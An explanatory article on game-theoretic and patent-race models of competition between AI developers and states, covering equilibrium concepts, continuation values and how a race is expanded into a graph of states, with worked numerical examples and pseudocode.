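# Game-tree models of AI developers' investment races and the scenarios drawn from them

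## What does it mean to treat an AI race as a game played over time?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states invest in research, year after year, each hoping to reach some advanced AI system before its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives researchers a way to write such a contest down. Strategists used it on arms races and nuclear deterrence long before anyone used it on AI, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

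In a game-tree model of an AI race, the rivals choose how much to invest, see what happened, and choose again. The modeller draws every course the race could take, works out how self-interested rivals would behave at each point, and follows that behaviour to the end.

### One budget decision

Suppose two developers must each set this year's research budget, either holding it at last year's level or expanding it at a cost of 2. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning if their budgets are equal, but a developer that expands alone wins 80 per cent of the time.

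The developers are the players in this game, and their actions are to hold or expand. A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to one developer, which here is the expected prize minus the cost of expanding. A modeller can also include things other than money, such as national security or avoiding an accident. Each cell below lists Developer 1's payoff first.

| | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 expands |
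|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Developer 1 expands | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the action that earns a developer the most, given what the other developer does. Expanding is Developer 1's best response whether Developer 2 holds or expands. If Developer 2 holds, Developer 1 earns 6 by expanding and 5 by holding. If Developer 2 expands, Developer 1 earns 3 by expanding and 2 by holding.

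A strategy is a complete plan for the whole game, which is just one action if the game has a single decision. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each developer, in which neither can gain by changing only its own. The table has one equilibrium, in the bottom right corner, where both developers expand and earn 3. Each would earn 5 if both held, but then either could gain by expanding alone.

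### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer most prefers to expand while the other holds, then for both to hold, then for both to expand, and least prefers to hold while the other expands. Any payoffs ranked in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their size.

Now suppose that hurried research endangers everybody, so that each developer loses another 2 in expected damage if at least one of them expands.

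| | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 expands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Developer 1 expands | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. Each developer now does best to hold if the other holds, but still does best to expand if the other expands. So there are two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both expand. In this game, a developer expands because it fears the other will.

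In another version of the game, the damage occurs only if both developers expand, perhaps because two simultaneous crash programmes lead to a confrontation.

| | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 expands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Developer 1 expands | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other. In two of its equilibria, one developer expands and the other gives way, and each developer prefers the one in which it expands. Chicken also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each developer chooses between its actions with set probabilities. In this game each expands half the time, so both expand one time in four. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) finds that this kind of equilibrium is unstable in chicken, so a small departure from it moves the players towards an outcome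 where one is aggressive and the other yields.

So one race can be any of these games, depending on how large the damage is and what sets it off. Most of the argument about which game the AI race "really" is comes down to that. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, work out where the line falls. Their race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth A and coming second B, a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, and both countries suffer a harm c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

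(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the payoff order of the stag hunt, when the inequality runs the other way. If x is 0.2 and the gap between first and second place is 10, the left side is 3. A harm of 2 then gives a prisoner's dilemma and a harm of 4 a stag hunt. (It takes a larger harm than in the tables above because these countries pay no separate bill for speed.)

Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt. They call it a trust dilemma because the assumptions that make winning look decisive also make the race extremely dangerous for a state that wants to survive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it presents as a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that "race" is the right word at all, since going fast is not clearly good even for whoever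 does it.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause, and compare the cost of losing control of a superintelligence with the value of winning safely. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In their model, when evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only equilibrium if that cost is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, only a mutual pause is stable. Between those figures, the game is a stag hunt. This range is wide, and it starts low enough to include a government that thinks catastrophe is only twice as bad as a safe win is good.

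Chicken seems to be the least common label for the race itself, though *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that maps AI risks onto six standard games, includes it. Roussel and colleagues find a region where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which looks like one outcome in Chicken, but there the gap in capability, rather than nerve, decides who yields.

### Adding years

The payoffs from a single round can give a misleading picture of a longer race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which two players choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Each gets 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A single round presents no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones. But Unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything at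 the end. Over the whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, two players who always choose Safe do better than two who always choose Unsafe, even though Unsafe still has the higher payoff in any given round.

To handle this, the modeller needs a state, which is everything about the race that matters for future play, and a transition rule, which gives the next state from the present one and the developers' choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out both for a race of this kind between two companies. Each choice moves a company forward by a fixed amount, 1 for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe. The race runs for at least five rounds and, from the end of the fifth, stops with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine rounds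 on average.

A game tree or a state graph can represent such a race. A game tree has a separate node for every possible history. Two companies with two actions each can produce four combinations in a round, and so 1,024 histories in five rounds. A state graph merges all histories that lead to the same state. If the future depends only on the round and on how many times each company has chosen Unsafe, there are 36 states after five rounds, because each count runs from zero to five. A setback in this race also wipes out past earnings, so the state must include earnings unless the two counts already determine them. With the round payoffs given above, they do, because each Unsafe choice adds 1.4 to a company's own earnings and takes 0.4 from its rival's, whatever the rival does.

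A strategy now has to cover every state, including states that the race may never reach.

Payoffs also arrive at different dates. Modellers usually multiply each later year's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number below 1, once for every year of waiting, and add everything up. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today. The continuation value of a state is what a developer expects to earn from that state onward if the equilibrium is played, and it follows a simple rule:

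value now = payoff this year + δ × expected value of next year's state

Suppose being two steps from the finish is worth 2 and being one step away is worth 6. A developer two steps away moves forward with probability 0.5 on its ordinary budget, or 0.8 if it spends 1 more, and its rival's behaviour does not change. With δ at 0.9, the ordinary budget is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the larger one 0.9 × 5.2 − 1 = 3.68, so the developer spends more. If it is a little less patient, with δ at 0.8, the values are 3.2 and 3.16, so it keeps the ordinary budget.

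Rival developers often set budgets without seeing each other's, and game theorists call such choices simultaneous moves. Each state then has a small table like the ones above, but each entry is this year's payoff plus the discounted continuation value of the next state.

### Empty threats and real ones

Once play extends over time, developers can make threats, and a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats they would have no reason to carry out. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) uses a standard example in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and an established firm then decides whether to fight. In an AI race, the established firm could be a leading developer, which earns 1 if the newcomer stays out, earns nothing if it accommodates the newcomer, and takes a loss if it fights.

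A leader's threat to fight any newcomer who enters can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because the newcomer believes it and stays out, so the leader never has to carry it out. But if the newcomer did enter, fighting would only cost the leader money. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The plan to fight doesn't meet this requirement just after entry, so in a single round of this game the newcomer enters and the leader accommodates.

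Some threats pass the test, such as the "grim trigger" that Abraham and colleagues consider. They extend their race over many rounds, each with a fixed chance that AGI arrives and some interim income if it does not. Under the grim trigger, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

Suppose first place is worth 11 and second place 1, x is 0.2, the harm is 2, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. In a year without AGI, two restrained countries earn 1 each, two accelerating countries earn 0.5 each, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5 while the other earns nothing. Permanent restraint is then worth 15 to each country. Accelerating for one year is worth 15.55 if the rival overlooks it, but 9.7 if it sets off permanent acceleration by both. The threat of retaliation therefore deters acceleration, and it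 is credible because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too.

A Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the present state, excludes this arrangement. The state in this race is "no AGI yet" both before and after the breach, so neither country can treat a cheat differently from a partner. Cheating therefore brings the gain from 15 to 15.55 without retaliation, and both countries accelerate from the start. A developer can still react to a rival's lead, because a lead changes the state, but it cannot punish past conduct that did not change the state. Anyone who computes only Markov equilibria of an AI race therefore rules out, by assumption, agreements that depend on such retaliation.

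Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, argue that the Markov restriction often removes many rival equilibria and makes models easier to simulate. They also defend it as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, in which "bygones are bygones". Bhaskar and colleagues consider the principled reasons for the restriction limited and offer one of their own, but they say it applies only to games in which players move one at a time, not simultaneously. So for developers who set budgets at the same time, the restriction is mostly a convenience.

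### Forecasts, scenarios and equilibria

A forecast gives probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance that both leading developers double their research budgets within two years, and anyone can later check what happened. A scenario describes one possible course of events, with no probability unless someone assigns one. For example, a laggard doubles its budget, the leader follows, and the race ends in the fourth year. An equilibrium describes consistent, self-interested play under the modeller's assumptions about the developers, their actions and their payoffs.

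Roussel and colleagues warn against treating an equilibrium as a forecast, noting that their framework does not predict which strategy the other player will choose. Such a forecast requires strong assumptions. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) lists them for game theory in general: players are rational, recognise the structure of the game, and form correct beliefs about each other's rationality and preferences.

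In the mixed equilibrium of the chicken game above, both developers expand one time in four. That probability is a forecast for real developers only if the payoffs are right and the developers play this equilibrium rather than one of the other two.

A modeller who wants scenarios from a race has to get from payoffs to equilibria and from equilibria to stories. Published work covers each step on the way, but the whole sequence is not an established method of forecasting AI development. It runs as follows:

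1. Specify the race: the developers, their possible investments, the states, the transition rule and the payoffs.
2. Expand it from the starting state into a graph of every state that play could reach.
3. Solve for equilibrium behaviour in each state, and state which equilibrium was chosen if there are several.
4. Trace the trajectories, the sequences of states and choices from start to finish that this behaviour and chance produce.
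5. Group similar trajectories into scenarios and describe each group by what its members share.

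## What did economists learn about research races before anyone modelled AI?

From the late 1970s, economists modelled companies racing for a patent, where the first to make a discovery takes most or all of the profit. Models of AI races take much of their form from this work. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote one of the main patent-race papers in 1983, returned to the subject with a model of two AI developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Unlike the patent-race models, it includes a risk of disaster that research creates and both developers share.

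Economists wanted to know when a research race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. They found that it depends mostly on whether a developer that has fallen behind can retake the lead.

### Races in which nobody is ahead

In the earliest models, a developer pays for a given chance of discovery per year, which economists call its hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means a chance of about 0.14 per cent on any given day. Jennifer Reinganum's papers of 1981 and 1982 let developers vary this rate over time and in response to how much each had learned, but in her equilibrium they ignore what anyone has learned.

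Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives the reason. Suppose the chance that z units of research fail to produce the discovery is e^(−z). For a developer that has already done u units without success, the chance that another z units also fail is

e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z)

After ten years of failed research, a developer is in the same position as a beginner, so its rival has no reason to care about those years.

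Reinganum's developers work harder as time passes, but Vickers traces this to two of her assumptions. She discounts the costs of research but not the prize, and her race has a fixed last date. When he discounts both and moves the last date far into the future, effort becomes constant. The result then matches a simpler model by Lee and Wilde (1980), in which each developer picks one rate of effort and keeps it.

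Rivalry still speeds up discovery in these models. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 a year. A developer working alone chooses a rate of 0.36, while two rivals choose 0.70 each. The expected wait falls from nearly three years to about nine months. But neither rival can take a lead, and Vickers concludes that these are "not really models of races at all".

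### How a small lead can end a race

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) added a finishing line. Two developers take turns paying to move forward. The first to cross the line wins the prize, and neither gets its spending back. Luck plays no part, and each developer sees everything the other does.

In a small version of the race, the prize is worth 10 to each developer, moving d steps in one turn costs d², and there is no discounting. A developer with no rival would move one step at a time, at a cost of 1 per step, so being three steps from the finish line would be worth 10 − 3 = 7 to it. Backward induction, which means solving the last states first and using their values to solve the states before them, divides the track into zones.

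| Zone | Steps left | Why the zone ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | Finishing in one turn costs 9 from three steps away but 16 from four, and the prize is worth 10 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | Jumping to three steps costs 4 from five away but 9 from six, and a clear run from three is worth 7 |
| 3 | 6 to 7 | Jumping to five steps costs 4 from seven away but 9 from eight, and a clear run from five is worth 5 |

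Suppose Developer 1 is in zone 1 and Developer 2 is not. Developer 2 cannot afford to finish in one turn. If it moves closer, Developer 1 will finish before Developer 2 can move again. So Developer 2 gives up, and Developer 1 moves to the finish line one step at a time.

The same thing happens further from the finish. If Developer 1 has five steps left and Developer 2 has six, Developer 2 could take control only by jumping to three steps left, which would cost 9 for a position worth 7, so it quits even though it is only one step behind. If both have five steps left, whoever moves first jumps to three, pays 4 for a position worth 7, and then faces no competition.

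A developer's lead depends on how much it values the prize as well as how close it is to the finish. Suppose Developer 2 values the prize at 20 and has seven steps left, while Developer 1 still values it at 10 and has six. Developer 2 can now afford to finish from four steps away, and it can afford the jump from seven steps to four, which costs 9 for a position worth 16. Developer 1 cannot afford the jump to three that would stop Developer 2, so it quits even though it is closer to the finish. Vickers shows that patience and efficiency at research can give a developer the same kind of advantage.

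All this depends on certainty. The developer in control can see every move and always has time to respond, so it can deter rivals by threatening to speed up and hardly ever has to carry out the threat.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that randomness alone is not enough to keep the trailing developer in a race. In its first model, discovery is random, but the longer a developer has spent on research, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any given moment. Developer 1 starts slightly earlier than Developer 2. The prize is large enough for one developer to make a profit, but both would expect a loss if both carried on until the discovery. Developer 2 drops out at once, even though its chance of winning would be almost as good as its rival's if it stayed in.

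To see why, suppose both developers keep investing. Each gains experience at the same pace, so Developer 1 is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it will never leave, so Developer 2, which would still make a loss, has to. Developer 2 can foresee this from the start, so it has no reason to invest at all. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption because an arbitrarily small head start, which mathematicians write as ε, is enough. Even one day would do. The result holds only if the prize is too small to support two developers and the order of experience never changes.

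### How a follower gets back in

Fudenberg and colleagues then let the follower overtake, or "leapfrog", in two ways.

One approach is to divide the research into stages. Before starting on the final invention, each developer must make a preliminary one, which it may make early by luck. A follower that gets lucky in this way moves ahead of a more experienced rival, perhaps far enough to make that rival quit. This gives the follower a reason to compete even when the prize is too small for both. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may still drop out at the start, stay until a certain date and then leave, or continue until the leader pulls away.

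The other way is to delay when developers see each other's moves. Suppose that in each period, each of two developers can do nothing, advance one step at a cost of 1, or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. The prize is 10. They choose at the same time and learn each other's choice only afterwards. If both reach the finish line in the same period, the one that has advanced further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

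When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, neither developer can be predictable. If the leader were certain to advance one step, the follower could sprint, tie, and earn 5 − 3 = 2 on average. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would not have needed to sprint. In equilibrium, the leader advances one step with probability 0.6, which makes a sprint worth 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0 to the follower. The follower quits with probability 0.6, which makes both of the leader's actions worth 7. The follower wins 12 per cent of these races but earns nothing on average. If the follower had three steps left, it could not draw level in one period and would quit.

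If periods are half as long and the developers move half as far in each, the follower competes only when it is within half a step of the leader. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. So all the competition in this model comes from the leader's delay in seeing the follower's progress. Fudenberg and Koh use a similar delay in their AI race, where a developer's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets the developer build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

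### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

In the models so far, developers mostly stay or quit. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let them choose how hard to work. They take Lee and Wilde's race and give it two equally difficult stages, so that a developer can be ahead, behind or level. Each developer knows which stage its rival has reached. In every state, its best effort follows one rule:

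marginal cost of effort = value after its next success − value now

With the cost used earlier, x²/2, the marginal cost of effort is x, so effort equals the gain from success. Solving their model with the earlier prize of 1, the earlier discount rate of 10 per cent and no fixed costs gives these figures.

| State | Effort | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|
| Both in stage one | 0.35 each | 0.18 each |
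| One ahead | leader 0.47, follower 0.25 | leader 0.53, follower 0.05 |
| Both in stage two | 0.70 each | 0.30 each |

The bottom row is the one-stage race from before, where winning raises a developer's value from 0.30 to 1, a gain of 0.70. A leader's position is already worth 0.53, so it gains only 0.47 by finishing. The follower's next success would bring it level and raise its value from 0.05 to 0.30, a gain of 0.25. When the follower catches up, the old leader's value falls from 0.53 to 0.30, and both developers work harder because each now has 0.70 to gain from the next success.

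The follower always has some chance of winning this race. The leader finishes before the follower catches up about 65 per cent of the time, and wins about 83 per cent of the time overall. In the race with certain progress, by contrast, a one-step lead was enough to decide the winner. If the follower has to pay a fixed running cost, however, it may drop out once it falls behind.

Grossman and Shapiro prove part of this pattern for any cost that rises ever more steeply with effort. As long as both developers stay in the race, the leader works harder than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. The developers' responses when one first takes the lead are less certain. The leader has a reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, but also a reason to relax because it faces weaker competition. In most of their simulations with an active follower, the leader sped up.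 The follower never sped up in these simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed an example in which it does.

In the model, sharing research can also make a race more intense. If the leader sells its stage-one result to the follower, the race moves to the bottom row and total effort rises from 0.72 to 1.39. With these numbers the sale is still worth making, because it raises the developers' joint value from 0.59 to 0.61. Grossman and Shapiro find other cases where the developers lose more from the extra competition than they save by not repeating the research.

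Vickers finds similar behaviour in longer races, and he and Harris continued this work in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In one of his models, the prize goes to the first developer to get a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war, so only the gap between them matters. Both work hard when they are close. Once one has a lead, both cut their effort sharply, though neither stops, and the leader will very probably win. In another model, the prize goes to the first to complete a given number of stages, and competition is fiercest when the developers are close to each other and near the end.

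### From one race to an industry's history

These races end with a winner, but companies go on competing afterwards. Vickers also models a sequence of patent races in which each result changes the companies' positions in the next. One company can become more and more dominant if competition in the product market is intense, while the lead can keep passing between companies if it is milder.

Ericson and Pakes (1995), in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, set out a more general framework with no finishing line. Each company has a level of quality, and its profit in a period depends on its own level and its rivals'. It then decides how much to invest to raise the chance that its quality will go up. Progress outside the industry can push its relative quality down. Companies can leave, and new ones can enter. The state is the list of all the companies' quality levels.

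In a common version of the model, an investment of x succeeds with probability ax/(1 + ax), where a measures how productive investment is. If a is 1 and x is 3, the probability of success is 0.75. If outside progress also cancels one step of quality half the time, the company moves up one step with probability 0.375, stays where it is with probability 0.5, and moves down one step with probability 0.125.

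A Markov perfect equilibrium of this model gives every company's investment, entry and exit decisions in every state. Economists usually compute it numerically, often with an algorithm by Pakes and McGuire. They can then simulate one possible history of the industry by starting from any state, looking up what each company does, drawing the random outcomes, and repeating from the next state. Two runs can end very differently even though the companies use the same strategies, because early luck changes how much they later invest. Repeated runs show how often one company comes to dominate and how long leads tend to last, which is hard to work out with algebra once several companies can enter and leave. Economists have since fitted models of this kind to data on real industries.

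### When the rivals are states

Vally Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998) applied race theory to weapons research. In it, the leader outspends the laggard, countries spend most when they are level, and both tend to spend more if the laggard catches up. Grossman and Shapiro's patent race follows the same pattern.

Under Grossman and Shapiro's effort rule, though, the laggard could spend more than the leader if the stakes were different. In a patent race, second place is worth nothing, so a follower that completes its next stage gains only a chance at the prize. But a state that builds a weapon second still restores the balance of power. Suppose superiority is worth 6 to a state, parity 4 and inferiority 0, and a further advance would add only 1 to the leader's position. The laggard then gains 4 from its next success and the leader gains 1, so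 the laggard spends more. If a further advance would give the leader a decisive advantage, the leader could spend more instead.

In *Military Technology Races*, Koubi (1999) gives the American "strategic defense initiative" of the 1980s as an example of a potentially decisive advance. If this missile-defence programme had worked, it might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons. She also cites spending figures to show how much of the superpowers' rivalry took place in research. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for roughly half of world military spending in the early 1980s, but about 80 per cent of world military research spending. Between 1981 and 1987, the American defence budget grew by 38 per cent in real terms, while its military research budget doubled from about $21 billion to $42 billion.

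These totals cannot show whether leaders outspend laggards. The American increase could have come from a leader pressing its advantage, a laggard trying to catch up, or one of two level rivals competing at full effort. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing who was ahead in each weapons programme and how each side's spending on it changed when the lead changed.

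## How is a race between AI developers written down and expanded into a graph of states?

In a patent race, a developer's position is the number of stages it has completed. AI research has no agreed list of stages, so the modeller must decide what counts as progress, as well as who is racing and what each developer can do and see. Each decision adds or removes possible courses of the race.

In *Tools for Mathematical Ludology* (ludology is the study of games), Riggins and McPherson (2019) list what the rules of a game must contain: the players, a way to describe the current state, a starting position, the choices open to each player in each state, the consequences of those choices, and the result when the game ends. They leave out how much the players value each result, which they treat as a fact about the players. This distinction also helps with AI races, because the rules determine which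 paths are possible, while the payoffs affect only which of those paths the developers take.

### A race of three steps

The following race is small enough to draw in full. Developers A and B each need three steps to finish. In each period, they choose simultaneously between slow research, which moves a developer one step and costs nothing, and fast research, which moves it two steps and costs 3. A developer that finishes first gets 10, and its rival gets 0. If both finish in the same period, each gets 2.5, on the assumption that competition between them destroys half the prize. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period.

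In state (a, b), A has a steps left and B has b, so the race starts at (3,3). If A chooses fast and B chooses slow, the race moves to (1,2). If both then choose slow, A finishes alone. A has paid 3 in the first period and receives 10 in the second, so this path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 to A and nothing to B.

### Who is racing, and what the state records

The players can be companies or countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model a race between two countries and assume that each country's companies follow its national priorities. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also has two countries as players, the United States and China. A model with one player per country has no path in which two American companies race each other while their government wants them to slow down.

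More players allow more of these conflicts. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game with eight roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. Even with only two options each, the eight players could produce 256 combinations of choices in a period, compared with four in the three-step race. Players can also have quite different goals. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI lab decides how to release a model, and a defender and an attacker then use the model as they race to patch or exploit software vulnerabilities.

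Abraham and colleagues' repeated race has only two states, one before AGI exists and one after, because AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round. They note that the chance might instead rise as research accumulates. The state would then have to record the accumulated research, because AGI would be more likely to arrive in the next round after ten years of work than at the start.

*The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper on two laboratories that compete for computing power, uses only the gap between their capabilities as its state. The gap is enough because the laboratories' profits depend on it and the race has no finish line. It would be a bad choice of state in the three-step race because it is zero at (3,3), (2,2) and (1,1), although nobody can finish in the next period from (3,3) and both developers are certain to finish from (1,1).

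Computing power, or compute, belongs in the state if its supply can change. In *The Power Game* the supply is fixed, and training new models competes with serving households. Suppose households spend 100 on AI services and total capacity is 100 units. Compute costs 1 per unit if the laboratories train nothing, 2 if training uses half of the capacity, and 10 if it uses 90 per cent. The laboratories' current choices determine this price, so the state doesn't need to include it. If the laboratories could build data centres, the state would have to include capacity, and a laboratory could build up an advantage in compute before using it.

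Money also belongs in the state when a developer can run out of it, or when sales pay for more research. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" models a loop in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce each other until the leader's rivals can no longer catch up. A model that leaves money out of the state has no paths in which a developer uses revenue from its lead to extend that lead.

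The state can also include safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh record both companies' capabilities and a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed whatever the companies do. A company whose capabilities have passed the threshold can only wait for it to catch up. If companies could pay for safety research, the graph would also include paths in which the leader makes the threshold rise faster instead of slowing the growth of its capabilities.

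### Technology trees

Representing capability as a single number means assuming that all research leads in one direction. A technology tree, familiar from strategy games, shows which technologies a developer needs before it can start on others. Avin and colleagues use one in their role-play. In each turn, an organisation divides a limited amount of AI talent between research and products, and chooses whether to work in public or in private. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether the project succeeds.

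A state lists which technologies from the technology tree each developer has. Suppose a basic technology unlocks two others, planning and robotics. A developer can then have nothing, the basic technology alone, the basic technology with either of the others, or all three. That makes five positions for one developer and 25 states for two. Each developer would have four positions if the three technologies came in a fixed order, and eight if it could develop them in any order.

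Two developers who each have two technologies would be level on a single scale, even if they are ahead in different fields. On a tree, a follower can get ahead by choosing the branch the leader has neglected. If the final product needs both branches, the developers may have reason to trade. If rivals can use published results, publication adds further paths, because one developer's success then moves everyone forward.

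### From choices to consequences

Each developer in the three-step race chooses between two levels of investment. *The Power Game* uses seven in its computations, and Fudenberg and Koh allow any speed from a full pause to a maximum. Neither developer in the three-step race can pause, so the race always ends within three periods. If they could, the race would never finish on some paths, and on others one developer would stand still while its rival caught up.

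The transition rule may include luck. Suppose fast research moves a developer two steps with probability 0.8 and one step otherwise. If both developers choose fast from (3,3), they reach (1,1) with probability 0.64, (1,2) or (2,1) with probability 0.16 each, and (2,2) with probability 0.04. They could already reach all four states without luck, but now a developer can pay for fast research and end up level with a rival that chose slow.

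A developer's progress may also depend on its rival's. The laboratories in *The Power Game* copy each other, so a lead shrinks unless the leader keeps adding to it. If imitation removes 20 per cent of a lead per period, a lead of 10 falls to 8 when both train equally. Abraham and colleagues suggest that acceleration could also cause minor accidents, leading to a public backlash that stalls development. In a model with this rule, the developer that hurries would fall behind on some paths.

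All these paths remain possible if the payoffs change, but the developers may choose different ones. At (2,2), fast research against a fast rival yields 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and slow research yields 0. If a tie were worth 5 instead of 2.5, fast research would yield 2, so a developer that expected its rival to choose fast research would choose it too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts winning and disaster into one formula. The race ends when one player deploys AGI, and that player expects

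(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Here V is the value of the market, S is the other player's share of it, π is the chance that the AGI is aligned (behaves as intended), D is the cost of a catastrophe and I is the investment. If V is 100, D is 500, I is 20 and the winner takes the whole market, deployment is worth 20 when π is 0.9 and −40 when π is 0.8. A small difference in how safe the players think AGI is can therefore determine whether anyone deploys it.

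The modeller must also say whom a disaster hits and when. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company faces its own risk of disaster, so one can lose everything while the other keeps its earnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both companies' profits. It can happen whenever capability is ahead of safety, even during a pause, so on some paths both companies stop and disaster still follows. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the harm comes only when AGI arrives.

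### What rivals can see, and when the race ends

In the three-step race, each developer learns its rival's position at the end of every period. If this information were hidden, B would have two steps left after a slow first period but could not tell whether A had two or one. B would have to make the same choice in both cases, even though fast research can win from (2,2) and can only tie, at a loss, from (1,2). These two positions form an information set, which is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. In *Finite State Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Fershtman and Pakes develop an equilibrium concept for such games in which each player's strategy depends only on what that player has observed.

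The state is larger when a developer's work becomes visible only after a delay, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden capabilities, where the lag is fixed. In a race with two speeds and a lag of three periods, each developer could have eight different sequences of unreleased work, so two developers would have 64 hidden combinations for every pair of public positions.

A race can end at a finishing line, on a fixed date or by chance. *The Oracle's Gambit* covers the release of a single generation of AI models and ends after a fixed number of rounds. It also assumes, among other things, full observation and strictly opposed interests between attacker and defender. Together, these assumptions guarantee that backward induction gives the game one value.

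Knowing when a race will end can change how developers behave long before then. Abraham and colleagues point out that if countries repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they accelerate in every round. Both accelerate in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Their choices in the round before can't change what happens in the last, so they accelerate there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The grim trigger described in the first section therefore works only if the race has no known last round.

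### Expanding the race

Once the rules are complete, a computer can find every state the race could reach. *Formal Game Grammar and Equivalence* (Riggins and McPherson, 2020) gives a procedure for drawing a game tree. The procedure starts with the first state, adds a branch for every combination of choices and every chance outcome, and repeats until every branch has ended. To build a state graph, the computer also checks whether it has already found each state it reaches.

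```
put the starting state in the queue and in the list of known states

while the queue is not empty:
    take the next state s from the queue
    if the race is over in s, go on to the next state
    for every combination of choices open to the developers in s:
        for every chance outcome that can follow:
            work out the next state t
            draw an arrow from s to t
            label it with the choices, the probability and the payoffs
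            if t is not in the list of known states:
                add t to the list and to the queue
```

Starting from (3,3), the computer finds (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1). It then takes (2,2) from the queue and finds that if both developers move slowly, they reach (1,1). That state is already on the list, so the computer adds only an arrow to it. Every other arrow from these four states ends the race. The whole graph fits in a table whose column headings give A's choice and then B's.

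| State | Slow, slow | Slow, fast | Fast, slow | Fast, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | (2,2) | (2,1) | (1,2) | (1,1) |
| (2,2) | (1,1) | B wins | A wins | Tie |
| (1,2) | A wins | Tie | A wins | Tie |
| (2,1) | B wins | B wins | Tie | Tie |
| (1,1) | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

The graph has five unfinished states, but the game tree has six decision nodes because (1,1) appears once after both developers choose fast and again after both choose slow for two periods. The tree contains 19 complete histories. A and B tie in 13 of them, and each wins three. These counts include every history the rules allow and are not probabilities, because the developers' strategies may make most of the 19 histories very unlikely.

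Some races have an endless tree but a small graph. In rock-paper-scissors, an example from Riggins and McPherson (2019), two players could keep drawing forever. Each draw adds a level to the tree but returns the players to the same state. If the developers in the three-step race could pause, they could also stay at (3,3) indefinitely. The tree would never end, but the graph would have only nine unfinished states.

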